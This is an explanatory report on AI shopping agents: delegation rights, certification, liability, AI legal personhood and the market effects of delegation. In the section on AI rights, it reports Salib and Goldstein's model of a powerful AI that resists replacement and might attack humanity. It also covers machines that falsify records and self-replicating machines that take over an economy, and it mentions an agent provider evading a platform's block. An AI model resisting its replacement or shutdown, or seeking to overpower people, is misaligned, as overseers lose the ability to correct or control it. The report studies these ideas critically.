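Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether an agent may work in a user's account. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have software do what the holder could already do by hand. The user remains the account holder and can withdraw the permission at any time. The right covers only whether the user must act in person, so it is narrower than a right to copy a site's data or to demand a special connection for software.

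In their model, a user, an agent provider and a platform first invest in making the agent work. The user sets up preferences and routines, the provider adapts its agent to the site, and the platform builds log-in systems and fraud protection. No contract can specify these investments in advance, because interfaces, threats and capabilities keep changing. Each investment is also worth much less outside this relationship. Once they have invested, the parties bargain over the surplus.

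The agent's work is worth V to the three of them together, before subtracting a risk cost K for things like fraud, privacy leaks and overloaded servers. With i for the provider's investment, the risk cost is

K(i) = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁i)

where ρ₀ is the risk with no investment and ρ₁ measures how quickly investment reduces it. Some of this risk falls on people outside the bargain, which makes it an externality.

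The model divides the surplus by Shapley value. Suppose the parties join the deal one at a time, each adding some amount to the total. A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across every possible order of joining.

Control matters because what a party adds depends on what the others could do without that party. Under platform control, the user and the provider can do nothing together unless the platform agrees. The law protects their right to go ahead under user control, so they can still get something from the account even if the platform won't cooperate.

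For example, suppose an agent working in a shopping account is worth $60 to the three parties after risk costs. Without the agent, the user and the platform could get $30 through ordinary shopping. Without the user's set-up work, the provider and the platform could get $12 by building an assistant. Without the platform, the user and the provider would get nothing under platform control and $18 under user control.

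| | Platform control | User control |
|---|---|---|
| User | $21 | $24 |
| Agent provider | $12 | $15 |
| Platform | $27 | $21 |

The total is $60 in both columns, so at this stage control affects only how the money is divided. Control affects the total earlier, by changing how much people invest.

Suppose the provider could make an improvement to its agent that adds $9 to the joint surplus and $6 to what the user and provider could get together without the platform. The Shapley rule gives the provider a third of the $9 under either regime, plus a sixth of the $6 under user control. The provider therefore gains $3 under platform control and $4 under user control. If the improvement costs $3.50, the provider makes it only under user control. This is the hold-up problem from the first section, with the platform holding the veto. If the improvement costs $6, the provider doesn't make it under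 either regime, even though it is worth $9.

Providers have the same weak incentive to invest in safety. A provider gains only $3 from a safeguard that prevents $9 of expected harm, so it won't build the safeguard if it costs more than $3. Zhang and Xu conclude that user control reduces hold-up but leaves providers spending too little on safety.

The formal model supports the second half of that conclusion less than the first. The provider still keeps a third of a safeguard's benefit when the platform has control. The model also assumes that the three parties always reach a deal, so the platform never uses its veto for its main purpose, turning away unsafe agents. On the other hand, the model treats harm to outsiders as a cost that the three parties share. A real provider might bear none of that cost, and would then have even less reason to prevent the harm.

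### Certified delegation

Zhang and Xu propose a compromise in which an agent earns protection by meeting a safety standard. If its risk cost is at or below a published limit K̄, the platform may not refuse it merely for being automated, and the rules of user control apply. If the risk is higher, the platform keeps its veto. Since investment reduces risk, the limit amounts to a minimum investment:

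K(i) ≤ K̄, or equivalently i ≥ i\* = (ρ₀/K̄ − 1) / ρ₁

The provider will meet the standard only if this pays:

S(i\*) − C(i\*) − F − c(i\*) ≥ R

Here S is the provider's share of the surplus under user control, C is the cost of its investment, F is a fixed certification fee, c is the other compliance costs, and R is the most the provider could earn without certification. Protection itself is worth one sixth of what the user and provider could get without the platform's cooperation, so if they could get very little, the provider has little reason to seek certification.

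The certified agent loses its protection if it keeps working after the user withdraws permission, evades security systems, or goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by paying for products when it only had permission to compare them.

Zhang and Xu compare the three regimes in a simulation. They chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any real platform. The highest possible total surplus in this example is 10.90, in arbitrary units.

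| Regime | Provider's investment | Total surplus | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | 1.01 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User control | 1.08 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation | 1.96 | 9.86 | 9.5% |

The surplus figures follow from the model's equations, but some of the paper's accompanying output and risk figures do not. Certified delegation does best here with a limit of K̄ = 0.0305, and it beats both alternatives for any limit between 0.022 and 0.047. Providers would meet a looser limit anyway, while a stricter one makes them spend more than the extra safety and quality are worth.

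The 9.5% is probably too optimistic for three reasons. First, the model uses a single number for everything the provider invests, so an agent that meets the safety standard automatically becomes better at shopping. In a version of the simulation meant to resemble online retail, extra investment was worth $3.73 billion a year through higher productivity and only $0.05 billion through lower risk, based on an assumed market size. Real safety requirements such as keeping logs would do little to help an agent find the right bicycle.

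The surplus of 9.86 also excludes the cost of running the certification system. Certified delegation beats user control by 0.87, or about 8% of the best possible surplus, so it would lose its advantage if the system cost more than that.

The provider would not meet this standard voluntarily either. With the parameters in the table, it would earn about 1.2 by meeting it and about 1.4 by falling short, even with no certification fee. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that the best standard may need support from subsidies, lower access fees or similar measures. A looser standard could attract providers without such help, but it would recover less of the loss.

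### When each regime does best

In this theory, user control is better than platform control when most of the value comes from the user's preparation and the agent's skill, and the user and agent can accomplish a lot without the platform. Platform control is better when most of the value comes from the platform's infrastructure, or when a careless agent could seriously harm others.

Shopping is close to the first case, because a mistaken purchase mainly hurts the buyer and an agent is good at tedious work like comparing sixty listings. Messaging is closer to the second, because an agent that summarises someone's chats also reads messages from friends and colleagues, who never agreed to that. Zhang and Xu use the Chinese messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao as their model for this kind of dispute.

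In their simulations, the two settings differ less than one would expect from the argument. User control beats platform control in both, by about 1% of the assumed market value in shopping and about 0.2% in messaging. Certified delegation does better still. Compared with platform control, it cuts deadweight loss from 20.2% to 9.6% in shopping and from 17.4% to 11.4% in messaging.

To find where platform control would do better, Zhang and Xu raised the initial risk in their simulation and assumed that under user control only 15% of the provider's investment goes to safety. They then varied how much the agent and the platform each contribute. User control did better in 3,737 combinations and platform control in 3,166. The case for a platform veto therefore depends on how much providers would neglect safety without one, which Zhang and Xu assumed rather than derived from the simulation.

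Platform control reduced the provider's investment compared with user control in all 14 variations of the model, and the best certified standard outperformed both in 13. These results make it less likely that the finding depends on an odd choice of numbers, but variations of one model can't show that real platforms and providers bargain this way.

The current position in the United States does not exactly match any of the three regimes. Amazon has a technical veto but has not been able to use hacking law to enforce it against Comet, and providers have no protected right of access. If Amazon's account is accurate, Perplexity got around the August 2025 barrier within a day. In the model, an effective workaround strengthens the provider's bargaining position. In practice, it also leads both sides to spend money on blocking and evasion, which does not benefit shoppers.

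### Who should certify, and can anyone trust them?

The model assumes a certifier but doesn't specify who it should be. A platform knows its own weak points and patterns of abuse best, but one that sells a rival assistant, as Amazon does, could set a standard that no competitor passes. A government agency would have less reason to favour the platform, but might be too slow to keep up with new agents and attacks. Zhang and Xu lean towards independent auditors under public oversight where the platform competes with agent providers. They accept certification by the platform for low-risk cases where it has little reason to exclude anyone.

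Independent auditors would not remove the risk of capture, because large agent providers can benefit from a demanding standard too. Suppose certification costs $1 million. The provider of an agent with 11 million users, as Muse had in early November, would pay about nine cents per user. A newcomer with 10,000 users would pay $100 per user. Users might gain the right to send an agent into their accounts but find that only a few large companies can supply one. Buyers keep more of the gains when providers compete, so such a standard could reduce the benefit the right was meant to give them. Scaling the requirements to the risk would help, with light checks for agents that compare products and stricter ones for agents that make payments.

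Some test results will also be wrong. To be confident that an agent is safe when risk is measured imperfectly, a certifier has to require a result better than the published limit, so some safe agents will fail. If it relaxes that requirement, more unsafe agents will pass. Zhang and Xu therefore want appeals for providers that fail and continued monitoring of those that pass.

Platforms have real security concerns. Software that holds thousands of customers' passwords is an attractive target for thieves, and systems that detect fraud from unusual behaviour may work less well when software is using the account. Goldman accepts that site owners need the power to fend off attacks, but expects them to claim more power than they need. On this view it makes sense to ask for evidence, and an auditor could check whether Muse really keeps passwords where the agent can't see them. Amazon's complaint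 that agents ignore its personalised recommendations is a much weaker security argument, since the customer may be using an agent partly to avoid them.

Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable, but if platforms control access, an agent that complies is easy to block. That gives providers a reason to disguise their agents, which makes fraud harder to detect. Certification could remove the conflict by requiring agents to identify themselves and forbidding the platform to refuse them merely for being agents. The platform could still suspend an agent that misbehaved, but would have to record its reasons and allow an appeal.

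A more basic objection is that a website belongs to its owner, who should be free to choose how people use it. Zhang and Xu would answer that the agent acts for someone who already has an account, so it is not a new business seeking access. But the account is governed by a contract, and Amazon's contract prohibits unauthorised agents. Goldman sees a conflict here, because people could accidentally break the law on sites they use every day if courts enforce every such clause, while a site owner who has clearly refused has little recourse if courts ignore them.

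The model also leaves out advertising, which pays for part of what many platforms offer. If agents skip the advertisements, a platform that has to admit agents may charge access fees or raise its other charges. Zhang and Xu allow for access fees to make the platform willing to take part. But a high enough fee would work much like a veto, so somebody would have to regulate it.

### Who pays for the wrong bicycle?

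Suppose the agent gets into the account and buys the bicycle with the frame that is too small. In the United States, the buyer probably has a binding contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person was aware of its actions or reviewed the terms. A federal law, the E-SIGN Act, also upholds contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. A buyer who started the agent and gave it a payment method will have trouble arguing that the purchase was someone else's.

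The law is less clear when an agent goes over budget. If a human agent ignores a $250 limit and pays $400, the buyer can sometimes get out of the contract, but not if the buyer gave the seller good reason to think the agent had authority. American agency law generally treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Comet was similar, although that ruling did not deal with purchases. If the software is a tool, an instruction the seller never saw may not help the buyer much.

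Existing protections fit such mistakes poorly. The uniform act lets a person cancel an order after making an error with a seller's automated system, if the system gave no chance to correct it and the person acts promptly. This helps someone who types 100 instead of 10, but it is much less clear that it helps someone whose own software chose the wrong frame. US law also limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but a charge may not count as unauthorised if the cardholder authorised the agent that made it.

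The right to return goods may matter more in practice. In the European Union and the UK, consumers can generally withdraw from an online purchase from a business within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. This right applies whether the buyer or the agent made the mistake. US federal law gives no general right to return online purchases, so the buyer depends on the shop's policy unless the goods are faulty or not as described.

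The buyer might also try to recover the loss from the agent provider. Success would depend on the provider's terms and on whether it was careless or made misleading promises. If the buyer approved the order, the claim is more complicated, because the provider can point to that approval. A buyer who approves orders without thinking may therefore take on responsibility for a choice the agent really made.

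Zhang and Xu propose dividing liability according to who can best prevent each kind of failure. Their proposal is not current law. The provider would be liable for agents that exceed their instructions, leak data or fail to keep logs. The platform would be liable for unfairly excluding certified agents and for its own careless security. Users would be liable for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding warnings, and certifiers for grossly negligent reviews.

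The small bicycle fits none of these categories, because the agent followed its instructions and neither the platform nor the buyer did anything wrong. The same reasoning would assign the loss to whoever could have avoided it most easily. That might be the buyer, who could have mentioned their height, but a provider that sells the agent to thousands of people could have it ask each of them their height. The agent can't pay, because current law doesn't let software own anything.

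## Theory: should machines hold property and contract rights of their own?

Proposals to let AI agents own property differ in how much standing they would give the machine, and for whose benefit.

If the machine is a tool, as American law generally treats it today, its acts count as those of the person or company using it. If the machine is a legal party for limited purposes, it has a registered identity and can hold assets and appear in court. To protect people, a provider might have to set aside $1,000 for each shopping agent, so that a buyer who lost $35 on a bad frame could claim from that fund. If the machine holds rights in its own interest, it can spend its money on its own goals, and neither its provider nor its user may take the money back.

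People use "legal personhood" for both of the last two positions. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) distinguishes fictional personhood, the kind a company has, from non-fictional personhood, and concludes that the non-fictional kind would be more coherent with existing law in at least some cases.

### Registration, assets and records

Hadfield and Koh start with the institutions that markets need. Firms must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, and few people would risk a contract with an unregistered firm. AI agents have no equivalent registration. One solution is to register every agent to a person or company that answers for everything it does. But the law rarely holds people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, and a principal normally answers only for what an agent does within its actual or apparent authority. The limits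 of that authority are hard to define when the instruction is something like "go make $1 million".

The other solution is to treat the agent like a corporation. It could sue and be sued in its own name, and would need assets that a court could seize. If an agent that orders stock for a factory has only $1,000 in assets and causes a $50,000 loss, the victim bears the other $49,000. The provider then has little reason to spend money preventing large losses, so the required assets or insurance would have to rise with the harm an agent could do.

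Records of past conduct would help too, because an agent that expects others to refuse its business after a breach has a reason to keep its contracts. Hadfield and Koh point out that longer records are not always better. A blacklist could permanently punish an agent for an accident, and traders might concentrate their business on a few agents with long, clean histories. Agents might also falsify their records. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Pei in which players can manipulate their records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players but can sometimes survive among players with medium-length lives.

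They also suggest a version of occupational licensing for agents that work in fields such as law or finance. Regulators can test a finished car, but to judge an advanced AI model they may need to see the training data and methods that its developer keeps secret.

### Trading instead of fighting

The case for giving machines rights for their own benefit is mainly about safety. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems whose goals conflict with people's and that can plan around what others will do. These systems are also moderately powerful, meaning that they might win a conflict with humanity but could not count on it. Salib and Goldstein place current models below that level because people can still switch them off, so their argument is about possible successors to today's shopping agents.

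Under current law, such a system would be property. An owner whose AI shares 40% of the owner's goals has a reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to resist. Governments would back the owner, so the AI has a reason to act against them too. Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between people and AI. Each player can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first.

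| Before rights | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would give each 3,000. The numbers are based on the assumptions that a successful attacker gains resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that it is better to attack than to defend, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most.

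Threats of punishment do not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing to lose. A bare right not to be deleted might help a little. In Salib and Goldstein's model, this right moves 1,500 from people to an AI that obeys while they exploit it, leaving payoffs of 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for people. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, and people do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone. But this result is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI would still need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave people with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. People also lose whatever such a right gives the AI, so the AI has reason to expect them to withdraw it.

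Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might sell a vaccine design in return for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, a completed trade is worth 3 to each side and no trade is worth 1. Without courts, a party that takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so neither will trade. If courts enforce the contract, breaking it yields only 2, so both sides keep it. An attack still yields 5,000, but it ends all future trade, and each side would earn more than that from 1,667 trades.

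| After rights | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The AI needs property rights as well, or its owner could take what it earned. It also needs the right to sue over deliberate damage, since otherwise people could force it to work by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein would not give it rights to privacy, to copy itself or to improve its own abilities, which they think would make people less safe. They take no firm position on political rights.

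### What the peace depends on

Peace is possible in the second table but not guaranteed. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of zero. Salib and Goldstein accept this and suggest granting rights before AI systems become dangerous. People would be giving something up by conceding early, which would make the concession a more believable sign that they intend to cooperate.

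Both sides must also be very patient for peace to be the better choice. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value people place on later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade, but extra rounds can make up for discounting only up to a point. If each side values the next trade at a fraction δ of the present one, trading for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.999 it is worth 3,000, so no number of rounds makes peace the better choice. A 0.1% chance in each round that trade will end for some other reason has the same effect. The payoffs are illustrative, but peace still depends on trade being valuable and durable enough compared with what an attacker could seize.

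The way the model counts past earnings also makes attacking look less attractive. An AI that trades for 1,600 rounds and then attacks ends up with 5,000, even though it had already earned 4,800. If it could keep those earnings, only the prospect of future trade would restrain it, and without discounting it would need to expect at least 1,667 more rounds at every point. Salib and Goldstein do require that the game have no fixed end.

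People must also continue to have something AIs want to buy. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AI becomes better at every task, because of comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she comes out $200 ahead if she pays an accountant $300 to do it and bills a client for that time. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use the chips for something more valuable. The argument would fail if the AI were short of energy instead, because people need energy to live and the AI would gain more by seizing the power supply than by trading with them.

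Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but neither side in those cases could copy itself or expect to outgrow its need for the other. AIs might do both, so the findings are weaker evidence that trade would keep peace between AIs and humans.

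### Control, enforcement and copies

The most obvious objection is that an AI with property could buy the means to overpower people. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference if the AI is very weak or unstoppable. For AIs in between, their model predicts conflict without rights, so the worst that rights could do is delay it. They concede that the delay could be harmful if the AI used it to become unbeatable. Their reply also depends on conflict being almost certain without rights, and they acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, including some that could allow peace without rights. In that case, rights would have less risk of conflict to reduce, and giving AI systems wealth would still add a danger.

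To limit the danger, they would attach duties to the rights. An AI could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight, and it might have to report how it used its computing power. Fines would have some effect because the AI would have property to lose. People would still give up a good deal of control. A buyer who uses a shopping agent keeps the residual control rights over the money, whereas an AI with its own rights would decide how to use whatever it owned, within the limits of those duties.

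Some experts fear that such rights would make it illegal to switch a dangerous AI off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that human rights often conflict and courts have ways of balancing them, so an AI's rights need not rule out a shutdown. Pausing a system may also do it no lasting harm, unlike deleting it. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further, proposing that an AI should have inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour) and of the computers it needs to exist. Creditors would then be unable to claim its most valuable assets, which conflicts with Hadfield and Koh's condition that courts be able to seize an agent's assets.

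Enforcement is a problem even if everyone accepts that AIs should have these rights. A contract in which people and AIs promise not to overthrow each other is worthless, because a breach might leave no court to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on many small contracts that ordinary courts can enforce, and on both sides wanting to keep those courts.

Copying makes enforcement harder. An AI that owes $50,000 could move its business to a copy with a clean record and no debts. Companies sometimes try this with new subsidiaries, but copying software is much quicker. A register would have to specify whether debts and records belong to the weights, to one running copy or to an account. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems, but suggest that copies that share the same goals and can coordinate are effectively one actor. If the law took that view, millions of other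 copies could lose their licence because of one copy's breach.

Nobody knows whether AI systems have moral status. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for moral status or a being must also be able to feel pleasure or pain, and scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness. Salib and Goldstein avoid the issue by basing rights on AI systems' observable behavior. In their model, people's payoff rises from 1,000 to more than 5,000 if peace holds, whether or not the AI's gains matter morally. But calculating total surplus requires deciding whether to include the AI's share.

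### A welfare theorem for economies with AI

According to the first welfare theorem of economics, nobody in a competitive market where everything that matters has a price can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) points out that the theorem assumes a simple division between people, who make choices and whose welfare counts, and everything else, which is a tool. He extends the theorem to economies where AI blurs that division.

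In his version, the welfare of party i is W<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>i</sub>, s), where x<sub>i</sub> is the party's goods and r<sub>i</sub> is its autonomy rights, such as a buyer's right to refuse an agent's purchase. The institutional state, s, covers public arrangements for matters such as delegation, manipulation, verification and liability. Autonomy is separate from goods because people may value making their own choices, and because satisfying a desire that someone else manipulated may not make them better off.

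Perrier also assigns each AI system a status before trade begins. A delegate chooses for a principal, and only the principal's welfare counts. A welfare subject's own welfare counts, for example because it can suffer. Perrier also allows an AI to count because it directs its own economic affairs. Skill alone is not enough, so an agent that out-negotiates everyone can still be a delegate. He does not claim that any current system is a welfare subject.

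The status assigned to an AI can change which outcomes are efficient. Suppose switching off an idle system would save its owner $100 in electricity. Leaving it on is wasteful if the system is a tool, but may be efficient if the system is a welfare subject that the shutdown would harm.

Perrier measures a delegate's misalignment as D, the value it puts on an option minus what the option is worth to its principal, and shows that, on a common scale,

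principal's loss ≤ D(chosen option) − D(best option)

For example, if an agent counts a $40 commission on one bicycle and nothing on another, D is 40 for the first and 0 for the second. The agent may choose the worse bicycle, but the buyer loses at most $40 as a result.

Under Perrier's theorem, a competitive equilibrium is still efficient if all of these conditions hold:

- A fixed rule or procedure settles which AI systems count before trade begins.
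- Every autonomy right that affects welfare has a price, an assigned holder or institutional protection.
- Each delegate pursues its principal's welfare, or a priced charge corrects its incentives so that it chooses what the principal would have chosen.
- Nobody can manipulate another party's autonomy, beliefs or preferences without compensation or regulation.
- Traders can verify quality, origin, liability and alignment, and prices reflect them.
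- Everyone takes prices as given, those whose welfare counts make the best choice they can afford, and the resources used by tools are fixed.
- Welfare varies smoothly, and those who count could always gain from some small change in what they buy.

The proof follows the classical one. Suppose another feasible outcome made someone better off and nobody worse off. The person who gained would need a bundle that cost more than their present one, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's bundle would cost at least as much as before. The new outcome would therefore cost more in total, which is impossible because the equilibrium already has the highest value the economy can produce at those prices. A delegate's costs appear in its principal's budget, so the calculation counts them only once.

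The theorem is more useful as a checklist than as reassurance about real markets. Its condition on delegates holds only if someone has already corrected the effects of misalignment, which is most of the practical problem. Perrier also takes each AI's status as given, so the theorem can't be used to settle whether machines should have rights. He does not prove that an equilibrium meeting all the conditions exists, and even if one does, it could be efficient and still leave most people poor.

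Failed verification could be especially serious if machines can copy themselves. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than the rest, and buyers cannot reliably tell them apart. In every stable equilibrium the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero. Reliable testing and registration would address this problem more directly than giving the machines property, because they would help buyers identify what they are buying.

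## Theory: what happens to prices and welfare when many people delegate?

Once most buyers have agents, sellers will respond and each agent's searching will affect other buyers. The gain to the whole market may then be quite different from one buyer's gain multiplied by the number of buyers.

### Cheaper transactions, and why adoption can backfire

The optimistic case is that agents will reduce Coase's transaction costs. Shahidi and colleagues expect this in searching, bargaining and contracting. Standard theories of bargaining assume that people want to finish quickly because their time is valuable, but an agent can bargain for longer than a person would. It can also run many negotiations at once and start them early, for example by discussing a summer rental a year and a half ahead. Agents can compare contracts too. Many people choose phone plans that don't suit the way they use their phones,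 and phone companies profit from the mistake. An agent that checked each plan against the customer's past usage would remove much of that profit.

Sellers would also have more reason to improve their products if agents ignored uninformative advertising and sent buyers to whatever was better value. And some markets could adopt rules that used to demand too much of people. Deferred acceptance, a procedure economists have known since 1962, can match workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the match they got. It works only if people rank all their options. Few people would rank a thousand jobs, but an agent could do it from a written description of what the person wants.

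The pessimistic case is that agents also make it easy to burden other people. Shahidi and colleagues' example is job applications. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and 100 employers have one job each. If each person applies to five employers, each employer reads 50 applications. Someone whose agent applies to 50 employers has a much better chance than the rest, so using the agent makes sense. Once everyone does it, each employer receives 500 applications, still hires one person, and may choose less well because there are too many to read carefully. The average applicant's chance is still one in ten, but every applicant now pays for an agent, and anyone who gave it up would fall behind. Both sides are worse off unless the agents save applicants more than they cost.

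One remedy is to charge for the costs that agents impose. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for many websites, already lets site owners charge automated visitors for reading their pages, and a small fee per application would work similarly. The size of the problem has to be measured, and the simulated markets in the next section offer some evidence.

The effect on prices is also uncertain. The internet largely failed to make shops charge the same price for the same product, although many economists expected it to because it made prices so easy to compare. Shahidi and colleagues suggest several reasons why agents might not do so either. If agents are good at finding the product that suits each buyer best, buyers have less reason to switch to a cheaper rival. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare, and their pricing software may learn to avoid competing. The last possibility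 is discussed later with the evidence from systems in use.

An agent may also reveal how much its principal is willing to pay. A seller who learns that the bicycle buyer would pay $300 can ask for $290. The seller could also offer a bicycle for $195 to someone who would pay only $200 and would otherwise have gone without. Such personalised prices can reduce deadweight loss, but the first buyer is $40 worse off than at the old price of $250.

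### What later buyers learn from earlier ones

People often choose a seller based on earlier customers' experiences. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents affect this shared knowledge. The model has a fixed set of firms and many buyers who arrive one at a time. A firm meets a buyer's need only if it passes a series of checks. For a caterer, these might include the date, the menu and a guest's dietary restriction, followed by qualities such as taste, which nobody can check before the event. Each buyer sees the feedback from earlier buyers, decides which firms to investigate and in what order, and buys from the first one that passes every check available before purchase.

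If a single payment covers those checks, a buyer ranks firms by this index:

index = V × Q − P − c/π

V is what the buyer gains if the firm meets the need, P is the price and c is the cost of investigating. π is the estimated chance that the firm passes the checks before purchase, and Q is the chance that it then passes the checks after purchase. The last term is the expected cost of investigating per success, so it is large for firms that usually fail.

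Buyers don't investigate a firm whose index is zero or below. If the index falls that low even for the buyer who values the service most, nobody investigates the firm again, so no new feedback arrives to show whether the low estimate was right. Lucier and colleagues call such a firm "lost", and this can happen to a good caterer after a few unlucky early enquiries.

An agent that makes the same checks more cheaply reduces c, which raises the index, so a firm can survive a longer run of bad luck. Lucier and colleagues prove that, at fixed prices, the market then keeps at least as many firms in the long run, and later buyers do at least as well.

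An agent can do damage by making more checks before a purchase. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is one caterer, who charges nothing, and that a suitable meal is worth $100. An enquiry costs $20. The caterer passes 99% of enquiries and then satisfies half the people who book. Buyers know the satisfaction rate but think the pass rate is equally likely to be 99% or 1%. The index starts at 100 × 0.5 − 20/0.5 = $10, so the first buyer enquires. Because the caterer nearly always passes, buyers as a group have a 98 in 99 chance of learning that the pass rate is 99%.

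Now suppose that agents also ask about something that the caterer gets right two-thirds of the time, but that buyers used to discover only at the event. The caterer passes the longer enquiry 66% of the time and then satisfies 75% of those who book, so it suits the same share of people as before. But the first enquiry has a 34% chance of failing. If the next buyer sees only "failed", the estimated chance of passing drops to about 17%, the index falls to 75 − 20/0.173 = −$40, and nobody enquires again. Buyers now have at most a 66% chance of learning that the caterer is good. If they learn this, each later buyer gains $29.50 on average; otherwise, later buyers gain nothing.

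The damage comes from combining different failures into one result. If later buyers could see which question the caterer failed, the deeper enquiry would do no harm in this version of the model, where prices are fixed. The platform would only need to publish how many times each firm passed and failed each question, not anyone's conversations.

The example leaves out the main benefit of deeper checks, which is that buyers avoid paying for something unsuitable. Lucier and colleagues include this benefit in simulations with 15 firms, five possible checks and 5,000 buyers. When agents made all five checks, an average of 13.3 firms survived if buyers could see the result of each check, but only 6.7 if they saw just the overall result. Buyers who saw only the overall result still did better on average as the number of checks increased, though not in every variation. The loss of good firms therefore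 seems to reduce the benefit of deeper checks more often than it cancels it.

Deeper checks can also raise prices. If an agent finds that only one of five bicycle shops has the right frame, that shop faces less competition than when the buyer thought any of the five would do. Lucier and colleagues show that this can leave buyers worse off even when no firm is lost and every result is visible. Cheaper checks still help buyers when firms set their own prices, though the proof covers only markets where the surviving firms are all alike.

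### Accurate recommendations and softer competition

Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, look more closely at how sellers respond. In their model, three firms each sell one product. Product A has the highest quality, followed by B and then C. A platform hosts two of the products and earns a percentage of their sales. Without AI, shoppers on the platform compare only those two.

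The model relies on a well-known bias in how people compare products. When the retailer Williams-Sonoma introduced a larger, more expensive bread maker, sales of its existing one rose, although neither its price nor its quality had changed. In the model, buyers comparing two products focus on price or quality, whichever differs proportionally more, and underweight the other. A buyer who values each unit of quality at θ gains θq − p from a product of quality q at price p. When the buyer focuses on price, they choose as if the gain were δθq − p, where δ is between 0.5 and 1.

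Guo and colleagues compare two ways of adding an AI that knows each buyer's tastes and can see all three products. Under assistance, the AI shows the buyer the two best products for them, and the buyer compares the two. Under what they call delegation, the AI picks the best product and the buyer accepts or refuses it. In this report's terms, that is approval, because the buyer can refuse.

For example, let A, B and C have qualities of 2, 1.3 and 1, and let δ be 0.6. The products cost nothing to make. Buyers are spread evenly between people who would pay nothing for a unit of quality and people who would pay $1,000. One buyer would pay $450, so A is worth $900 to this person, B $585 and C $450. If the platform hosts A and C, Guo and colleagues' formulas give these results:

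| | No AI | Assistance | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of A | $343 | $230 | $383 |
| Price of B | Not seen | $40 | $66 |
| Price of C | $86 | $15 | $26 |
| This buyer chooses or accepts | A | B | B |
| This buyer's gain | $557 | $545 | $519 |
| Average consumer surplus | $678 | $785 | $692 |
| Average total surplus | $898 | $925 | $925 |
| Share of people worse off than with no AI | | 2% | 57% |

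Without AI, the buyer compares A with C. A costs four times as much but has only twice the quality, so price stands out. A's extra quality seems worth $270 (60% of its real worth). That is slightly more than the $257 difference in price, so the buyer chooses A.

The assistant correctly ranks A first and B second for this buyer. But A's extra quality over B, worth $315, seems worth only $189, just less than the $190 price difference. The buyer therefore switches to B and ends up $12 worse off than without AI, even though A is now much cheaper and would have brought a gain of $670. Guo and colleagues call this an alignment paradox, because accurate rankings lead to a worse purchase. If the assistant had shown A next to C at the same prices, this buyer would have chosen A.

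Only people who were close to indifferent make this mistake, so the assistant harms about 2% of people in the example and benefits buyers on average. Buyers gain mainly because the assistant brings in B, which forces both of B's rivals to cut their prices.

Approval removes the distorted comparison. If sellers kept the prices they charged under assistance, the AI would choose A and the buyer would gain the full $670. But buyers who underrate quality switch readily to cheaper products, which had held prices down. An agent that values quality correctly switches less readily, so sellers charge more. In this example, everyone buys the same product under approval as under assistance but pays two-thirds more for it. Most of the 57% who lose compared with having no AI are people who keep buying A and now pay $40 more for it. People who used to buy C or nothing gain enough to raise the average slightly.

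The platform's interests differ from the buyers'. Hosting A and B would not change prices under either AI mode, because the AI sees all three products anyway, but the platform would earn a commission on the two products that bring in the most money. Those sales total $231 per person under approval and $138 under assistance. More generally, in Guo and colleagues' model, the platform earns at least as much from approval as from assistance wherever they can solve for prices under both modes. A platform might therefore let its AI choose for people because this supports higher prices, and describe the change as a convenience.

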